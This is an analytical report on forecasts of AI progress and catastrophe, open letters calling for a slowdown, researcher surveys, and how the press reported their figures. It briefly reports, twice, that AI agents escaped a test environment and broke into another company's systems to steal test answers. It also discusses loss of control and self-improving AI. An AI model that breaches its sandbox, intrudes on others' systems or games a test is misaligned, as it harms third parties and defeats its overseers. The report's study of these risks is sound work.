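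In May and June 2026 the institute asked about catastrophe, which it defined, as in the 2022 tournament, as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), suggest that beliefs about the speed of AI progress account for much of the worry. The two estimates for 2100 are close to those superforecasters and AI experts gave in 2022, although the people and the conditions were different. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to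 act before one this large. A catastrophe on this scale could leave 90% of people alive, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

The next wave, in June and July, covered benefits. Experts expected Americans born in 2100 to have a life expectancy of 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. They expected people's satisfaction with their lives to barely change in either case.

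### Economists and growth

Experts also forecast that, if AI progress is rapid, advanced economies will be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% growth, rather than 35 years at 2%. Growth that fast would be an enormous change, but it is modest for a world in which machines have been able to outdo the best human workers since 2030. The median expert saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

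*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compares economists' forecasts with those of people in the AI industry and AI policy, superforecasters and the public. The institute's researchers wrote it with colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. They separate the question of how quickly AI will improve from the question of how a given improvement would affect growth, productivity, employment and inequality.

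Arguments about AI and growth often mix up these two questions. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 2% and an AI engineer forecasts 6%. If both say 5% when told to assume rapid progress, they disagree about the technology, and new test results could bring their forecasts closer. If the economist still says 2% under that assumption, they disagree about the economy, for instance about how much the tasks that machines can't do, or aren't allowed to do, would limit growth. An engineer's expertise is of little help in settling a disagreement about the economy.

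### The forecasts about mathematics

The clearest test so far concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Six were still unsolved when researchers made the forecasts below.

| Forecast | What had to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | It becomes feasible for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Even chance by 2050 |
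| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, August and September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assists in solving one | 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030, 60% by the end of 2040 |

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the agents found a case in which the equations "blow up". OpenAI also produced a version of the proof that the proof-checking program Lean verified.

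The AI Impacts forecast from 2023 was therefore about 24 years too late. The survey team counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so by that definition the milestone may have arrived before September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the later survey's date as about 2054, so a further year of progress had not made researchers expect the result any sooner.

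LEAP's question has stricter terms. It resolves as "yes" if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with what they testify was substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have made it without AI. If there are no credible reports, the question resolves as "no".

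The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. A dispute over how much the humans contributed should matter little for LEAP, since the solution counts either way. Timing could matter more, because the Clay Institute considers awarding a prize only after a solution has been published, withstood at least two years of scrutiny and gained broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the prize. If the Clay Institute makes no statement until that process is over, the 2027 question will resolve as "no", even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

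LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records that some sceptical panellists had relied on this delay, so their low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 don't show that they thought AI couldn't solve the problems. Others were wrong about the mathematics. They argued that such problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs that current models can't supply, and pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Panellists with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. The eventual result did concern Navier–Stokes, but it came from a different company.

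Events that experts give a 10% or 20% chance should sometimes happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. If the 2030 question resolves as "yes", the median forecast of 20% will receive a Brier penalty of 0.64, while the most confident quarter of experts, who gave at least 50%, will receive 0.25 or less.

### Other forecasts that events have tested

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers. LEAP asked experts to predict the highest score that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath's first three difficulty levels by 1 January 2031, as reported by the research group Epoch AI. The median expert predicted 75%, and only 23% expected 90% or more. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, a LEAP panellist who made many of the same mistakes.

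In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length is measured by how long a task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a new model from Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that this revenue had reached $100 billion by July.

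These comparisons probably exaggerate how much the forecasters underestimated AI progress. As of December 2026, progress may already have passed a forecast for 2030, but no one can confirm that a forecast was too high until 2030 arrives. The forecasts that events have settled early are therefore mostly the ones that were too cautious.

Some misses also have simple explanations, such as a starting figure that was later revised. Todd notes that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the real figure was 5.7%. But the institute had shown them a starting value of 2%, which the researchers who produced it later raised to about 4.1%. Panellists had predicted that use would double, but it grew by about two-fifths from the revised figure, so they overestimated its growth even though they underestimated its level.

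Forecasts that all resolve on the same day provide a fairer test. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress by the end of that year, and 421 did. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior, with many working in AI. They were far more worried than typical researchers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Half expected HLMI by 2030.

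| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when they answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
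| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(During the survey OpenAI announced a model that raised the starting scores for FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-Bench Verified to about 72%, so some respondents had an easier task than others.)

The group's forecasts were nearly exact on two of the five tests of ability, too low on two and too high on one. Its revenue forecast was much too low, even though its members were among the most enthusiastic forecasters, and it expected far more public concern than there was. OpenAI also raised, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which the group had given only a 30% chance of happening.

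Forecasters mostly underestimated what AI could do. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd attributes his own errors partly to doubting that a speed-up in 2024 would last. He also came to think that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so scores that look negligible can soon become high. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

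The 2023 AI Impacts dates for HLMI (2047) and full automation (2116) remain untested. The miss on mathematics is only a limited reason to suspect that both are too late, because a proof can be checked automatically, while much of the work in a hospital or on a building site can't.

### Why this record says little about extinction

The more worried forecasters were better at predicting AI's progress, which lends some support to their views on extinction. LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 about five times higher if progress is rapid, so anyone who underestimated the speed of progress has a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. But the experts' 10% estimate for rapid progress is itself a guess about what would happen next, and it can't be tested against benchmark scores.

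In the AI Digest results, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's events about as well as those who expected it later, with no statistically significant difference. Accuracy over twelve months therefore couldn't show which group was right about the following decade, let alone about extinction.

Extinction also depends on things that forecasters predict less well than they predict test scores. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that in a well-known set of predictions about AI up to 2026, the technical forecasts held up while most of the political and cultural ones did not. Whether people lose control of AI may depend on how companies compete, what governments forbid and how governments respond to early accidents.

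Direct evidence of which forecast was better would come too late and would be weak even then. If AI caused extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 97%. The ratio of these estimates is 1.03, so humanity's survival to 2100 would make the superforecasters' estimate only slightly more credible relative to the experts'.

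Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. LEAP's experts give a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. These events could show which forecasters understand how AI causes harm, but someone who correctly predicts an expensive cyberattack could still be wrong about whether humanity would survive an AI it couldn't control.

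## Open letters, public warnings and support for slowing down

People who sign an open letter publicly put their names to a request, but they usually give no probability, and they are self-selected rather than chosen by organisers as the members of a forecasting panel are. Many of those asking for a slowdown in 2023 had no part in building the leading models. By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies were asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing their own industry.

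### Four statements

| Statement | What the signatories asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including AI professors, executives and members of the public |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | At launch, more than 350 AI researchers, engineers and executives |
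| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | At launch, more than 800 scientists and public figures; later, more than 100,000 people |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development | At launch, 1,134 employees of AI companies |

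The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the pause letter within weeks of GPT-4's release. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause voluntarily. They included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Anyone could sign online, and the early list included people who had not signed, among them Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many AI researchers supported a pause.

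Signing the letter carried no obligations, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after he signed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signatories and found that relatively few of those who replied saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. Many worried more about competition between companies, and many doubted that a pause would happen.

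The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, avoided such ambiguity in May 2023 by publishing a single sentence. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre listed AI scientists separately from other notable figures, so this statement is the better evidence of concern about extinction among prominent researchers. But it gives no probability and proposes no policy, so signatories could put the risk at 1% or 50% and need not agree on whether to close the laboratories.

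The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories ranged from Bengio and Russell to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. They asked for more than the others had, a ban on developing superintelligence, but the ban was conditional, so someone who hopes to see superintelligence one day could support it. One condition for lifting it was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, though the signatories didn't specify how to measure that consensus.

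### What the companies' employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, because the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research. Its signatories all worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

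A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Many signatories may have been reacting to that event. The AI researcher David Krueger guessed that many felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

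The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support it. The signatories' own comments vary more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

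The signatories say that no company can safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. A company that slows down alone loses customers and influence to the other, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does, and they end up with a result that neither wanted. If AI companies are in this position, an employee can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still work at full speed.

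Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks AI companies exaggerate the extent to which slowing down is purely a coordination problem. He says anyone doing something very dangerous "should just slow down", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

### Why signatures don't give a percentage

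Survey organisers know how many people they invited, but nobody knows how many researchers saw an open letter, how many of them disagreed with it, or how many agreed but preferred not to sign. The University College London team's list of AI authors had 165,226 names, and 350 signatures amount to 0.2% of that. Nobody asked most of the people on the list, so this figure doesn't measure how many researchers think reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

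Researchers may not sign a letter for reasons unrelated to its text. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, was already concerned in March 2023 but did not sign the pause letter. He was working for Google, and after leaving he told *The New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise companies publicly until he had quit. He signed the statement on extinction in May.

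In July 2023 BCS, a British professional body for people who work in computing, published a letter describing AI as a force for good rather than a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, nearly four times as many as had signed the statement on extinction at its launch. The difference reflects whom each organiser could reach and how long the list stayed open, as well as what people believed, so it doesn't show which view is more common.

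The 2026 signatures show that some senior people at each of the rival companies agreed on a carefully worded request. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that they showed "such strong consensus" across the firms. Establishing consensus among the staff would require knowing how many did not sign.

### A rough share of the companies' staff

The organisers of the 2026 statement accepted only employees of frontier AI companies and checked signatories' identities, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on the first day to more than 1,200 on the second.

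The 1,171 signatories were a minority of the companies' combined staff, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ several thousand people.

Their share of the research staff is harder to estimate, because companies rarely publish how many of their employees do research. If the companies employed 5,000 researchers and every signatory was one of them, 23% signed. If they employed 10,000, the share was 12%. Both figures are slightly too high, because some signatories have other jobs. One is Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and another heads Anthropic's work on public benefit. The share could also vary widely between companies.

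Even 12% is a lot of people to agree in public that their own industry may need a way to slow down. But signing took less courage than it might seem, because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape its language, so OpenAI researchers who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. Meta's employees may have risked more by signing, because their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article opposing this approach on the same day.

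*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers make a pledge that would take effect only once certain conditions were met, committing them to personal sacrifices to slow work on AI capabilities. It argues that the number willing to make this pledge would be better evidence of how strongly researchers feel than signatures on an open letter, even if the pledge never took effect.

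### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he accuses both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

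In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon also wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words when they talk to the press. If he is right, public statements understate how worried the companies' researchers are. But this is one person's impression of his former colleagues at two workplaces. The 2022 survey of natural language researchers found that people were often wrong by about 20 percentage points when they guessed how many colleagues shared a view.

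Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

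Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

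The table puts these numbers beside others that Scribner (2026) collected in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
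| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | No number, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" |

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 41% of the researchers asked about the next 100 years had already given at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Hubinger's 10% estimate is far more alarming because it covers only ten years and counts only the death of everyone. Hubinger works on AI safety, and researchers in that field are far more worried than AI researchers in general.

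Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", so his own estimate of 10–20% shows little more than that he takes the danger seriously.

On 28 September, a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder published a paper warning that the "window for action may close" if AI systems begin improving themselves, as Olson reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026). In November, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its summary begins "Experts agree", but a list of people who chose to sign can't show that experts in general agree.

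### Scientists who reject the warnings

LeCun has argued against fears of extinction for years. He holds that language models don't understand the physical world and cannot plan properly, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also argues that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. In his view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals, whereas engineers choose a machine's objectives and can build in limits.

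Part of LeCun's case has weakened, because by late 2026 AI agents could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to do without some ability to plan. Better models don't refute his separate point about drives. The reply to that point is that a system can do harm without wanting power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were trying to get a better score on a test. LeCun could answer that this was an engineering failure of the kind engineers learn to prevent. The disagreement is then about whether engineers will learn quickly enough when the systems are more capable than they are.

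Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, sided with LeCun against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in a public debate in June 2023. She has long objected to stories in which a superintelligent machine destroys humanity by carrying out a badly worded instruction. She argues that a machine clever enough to outwit everybody would have enough common sense to know what people meant. Those who fear such machines reply that a machine could know what people want without being motivated to do it, just as a confidence trickster can understand a victim's wishes very well without wanting to fulfil them.

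Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, once compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He mainly meant that the danger was far off, which has become harder to defend as companies report that AI already does much of their programming. He has also said that he doesn't see how AI would cause extinction, and those who warn of it need to show how it could. Scribner lists possible routes, such as new biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, but these are only outlines, and a researcher can reasonably doubt that any of them would kill everyone.

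Other critics want more regulation. In 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the pause letter, even though it cited their well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that talk of hypothetical "digital minds" distracted people from harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They disagreed with the letter about priorities, so they shouldn't be counted among those who want AI to develop faster.

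The critics' position also has some official support. Scribner notes that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Hubinger and Nanda could accept that finding, since they were warning about future systems.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think AI companies profit from frightening people, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful and therefore attractive to investors. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and called for the leading laboratories to be ready to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

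The timing is some evidence that the warning was insincere, but not proof. Amodei had signed the statement on extinction three years earlier, and in January 2026 he and the head of Google DeepMind had both said that they favoured a slower pace, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic also planned to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That seems unlikely to be advertising, but it is only weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

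Critics also say that leading companies want rules that would hold back their competitors. Ng said in 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. Huxiu reports a similar suspicion about the 2026 petition, that companies which had lost their lead were trying to change the rules through regulation. China has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In the newsletter SmarterX's summary, Zuckerberg argued that the question is who gets to use superintelligence rather than whether it arrives. He has an interest too, since a coordinated slowdown could limit what Meta is allowed to build.

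Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. This suggests that the companies are not eager for regulation, and that they find it easier to request an international system, which might never exist, than to accept an audit next year.

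These suspicions apply more to official company statements than to Coxon, who gave up his job, or Hinton, who left Google. The employees in the Palisade videos said that their fears were sincere and not marketing, and that their laboratories celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Criticising an employer in public seldom helps a career, which suggests that such warnings are sincere, but they may still be wrong.

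### How many researchers want to slow down

Surveying a sample of researchers is a better way to find out whether they want a slowdown. The results below come from surveys with quite different questions.

| Survey | What respondents considered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The speed of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future | 35% slower, 27% the current speed, 38% faster |
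| University College London, 2024 | Whether AI should develop as quickly as possible | 29% yes, about 40% no |
| Field, published in 2025 | When people should build AGI | 23% as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, 7% never |
| Survey reported in November 2026 | Whether to slow or stop frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that the 2023 respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Only about 5% wanted it to be "much slower", while about 16% wanted it "much faster". The pause letter's signatories clearly did not speak for most of these respondents.

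In the newest survey, however, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (7 November 2026). He took this as a sign that concern about the pace of AI is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners.

If the 2023 and 2026 samples were comparable, opinion would have moved a long way in three years. Such a shift is believable after the breach at Hugging Face and the summer's progress, but part of the difference may come from how the questions were worded. AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, which includes better medical software. The 2026 survey asked about frontier development, which only a few companies do, so a university researcher could favour slowing it without giving up any of their own work. The 2026 figure also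 combines people who would slow development a little with people who would end it.

The majority may also not extend to the whole field, depending on who received an invitation, how many replied and the exact wording they read. If the majority was narrow, a modest non-response bias could have produced it. The result is good evidence that support for slowing down is common, but weaker evidence that most researchers share it.

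How well the signatories represent their field depends on which statement they signed. Researchers who want to slow frontier development now would probably also want the tools to do it, so the request in *Pacing the Frontier* may well have majority support. Majority support for the Statement on Superintelligence is more doubtful, because researchers can favour a slower pace but oppose a ban. The survey also doesn't show that most researchers share Hubinger's fears. They may want to slow down because of cyberattacks, lost jobs or a feeling that society can't keep up. When Karanam and her colleagues asked researchers for their greatest worry in 2024, few named existential risk, even though warnings from people who build AI were already common in the news.

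Researchers who agree on slowing down may still disagree about what would have to change before development could speed up again. In July 2026 *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposed asking experts in the United States and China which risks from AI they believe in and how best to address each one. It predicted "many contradictory responses and no clear majority", though it expected views to converge as the risks became more apparent. That prediction is consistent with a majority supporting a slowdown.

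## How the figures have been reported to the public and to governments

Most people learn what AI researchers believe from a headline, a talk or a briefing. Four figures have spread especially widely: that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction, that researchers put the chance at 5%, that 36% fear a "nuclear-level" catastrophe, and that only 3% worry most about extinction. All four are based on real survey results. Journalists and campaigners distorted some of them, but several of the distortions started in summaries by the researchers who ran the surveys.

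### "Half of AI researchers"

In August 2022, Katja Grace published the first results of that year's AI Impacts survey in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). She explained that the older question about "extremely bad" outcomes had come to seem ambiguous, so she had added two questions that named human extinction. The median answer was 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment through a failure to control AI, and 5% for the same outcome from AI in general. Grace called this mismatch weird.

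The 10% figure became widely known the following spring through Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology. They had presented their case to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and on 24 March 2023 their center released a recording, *The AI Dilemma*. According to a transcript by The Singju Post, the speakers gave the figure twice for emphasis, then asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who made it thought it had a 10% chance of crashing.

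On the same day, Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Harari opened a *New York Times* essay with the same image (Harari, Harris and Raskin, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, 2023). Raskin used it again in a television interview with the NBC presenter Lester Holt, which *Video Link* transcribes. When Holt asked for his own view of the risk, Raskin said he didn't know.

The three versions sound alike, but each matches a different survey question.

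| Version | Claim | Matching question in the 2022 survey | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct from their inability to control AI | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 162 | Median of 10% |
| Essay | Half of "over 700" researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar from future AI systems | AI advances cause extinction or similar | 149 | Median of 5% |
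| Television | Nearly half see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome like extinction | The overall effect of HLMI is "extremely bad" | 559 | 48% gave at least 10% |

Holt's version is the most accurate and rests on by far the most answers. The talk's version rests on answers from 162 people, at least 81 of whom gave 10% or more, and it leaves out the words about disempowerment. Harari and colleagues kept those words but dropped the part about control, so their sentence describes the general question, on which fewer than half of the respondents gave 10% or more. Their readers would also have thought that at least 350 researchers gave such an answer, because the essay didn't mention that only some of the 738 people who took the survey saw each question.

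The essay described the respondents as top academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". The survey had invited people who had published papers at two machine learning conferences, and 17% of them replied. Some respondents did work at leading companies, but that was not why they were invited. This matters because the essay's comparison with a plane assumes that the worried people are the ones who built it. Aircraft engineers also have test results and crash records to draw on, whereas the respondents were guessing about machines that did not exist.

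Even a careful journalist would have had trouble finding the count of 162 responses. AI Impacts' results page gave the total number of responses and noted that some were partial, but readers had to download the data to see how many people answered each question. The organisation has since acknowledged in its FAQ that its terse write-up may have contributed to misunderstandings. Some critics who found the small counts wrongly assumed that most respondents had refused to answer.

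The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim in her newsletter that spring and was not convinced, but the talk's figure was more imprecise than wrong. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and in the larger 2023 survey, 51% of the 661 people who answered the same question gave a probability of at least 10%. The remaining weakness is that nobody has been able to check whether the people who replied are representative of AI researchers in general.

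By then the survey had been cited well beyond the talk. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations, five of them in *The New York Times* and others in *The Economist*, Bloomberg, Vox and Politico.

### "A 5% chance"

The short version was different when the 2023 results appeared in January 2024. An accurate summary would have been that the median respondent gave a 5% chance, as Grace had said of the equivalent result in 2022. Scientific American conveyed this without the word "median", reporting that half of respondents predicted "a probability of 5 percent or more".

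Most headlines gave a shorter version, such as Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* and Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Both suggest that researchers had agreed on an estimate, but the survey respondents differed widely. About four in ten gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and one in ten gave it 25% or more. The headlines also reduced "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction alone.

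The coverage under such headlines contained more mistakes, including BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, a report by IFLScience, and The Independent's video *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*.

| Outlet | What it reported | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor | Nearly 58% agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences | 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance |
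| Gizmodo | A 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity | The median for the question about losing control was 10% |
| BroBible | More than 1,500 researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% | About 1,560 gave an extremely bad outcome 5% or more, and many gave far more |
| IFLScience | The mean prediction was 5% | The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2% |
| The Independent | 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes | 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave at least 5%; among all respondents it was 58% |

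Most of the numerical errors in reports of the survey made researchers look less worried than their answers did. Replacing "at least 5%" with "5%" leaves out everyone who answered 20% or 50%, and calling the median a mean hides how high some of the answers were. Headlines about wiping out humanity were still alarming, and critics in Scientific American complained that the survey exaggerated the danger.

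IFLScience wrote "greater than 10 percent" instead of "at least", but it was quoting the paper, so that error came from the survey team. BroBible followed its misleading first sentence with long quotations from the paper's abstract, so readers who continued would have found the correct figures.

A 5% chance is also easy to misremember as 5% of researchers, as in "only 5 percent of researchers see a high chance of extinction". In fact, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The Independent made a related mistake when it applied a percentage of one group to another.

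### "Nuclear-level catastrophe"

Michael and colleagues used the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" in their paper as a label for a statement that 36% of the natural language processing researchers in their 2022 survey agreed with. They note that respondents saw only the full statements, not the labels.

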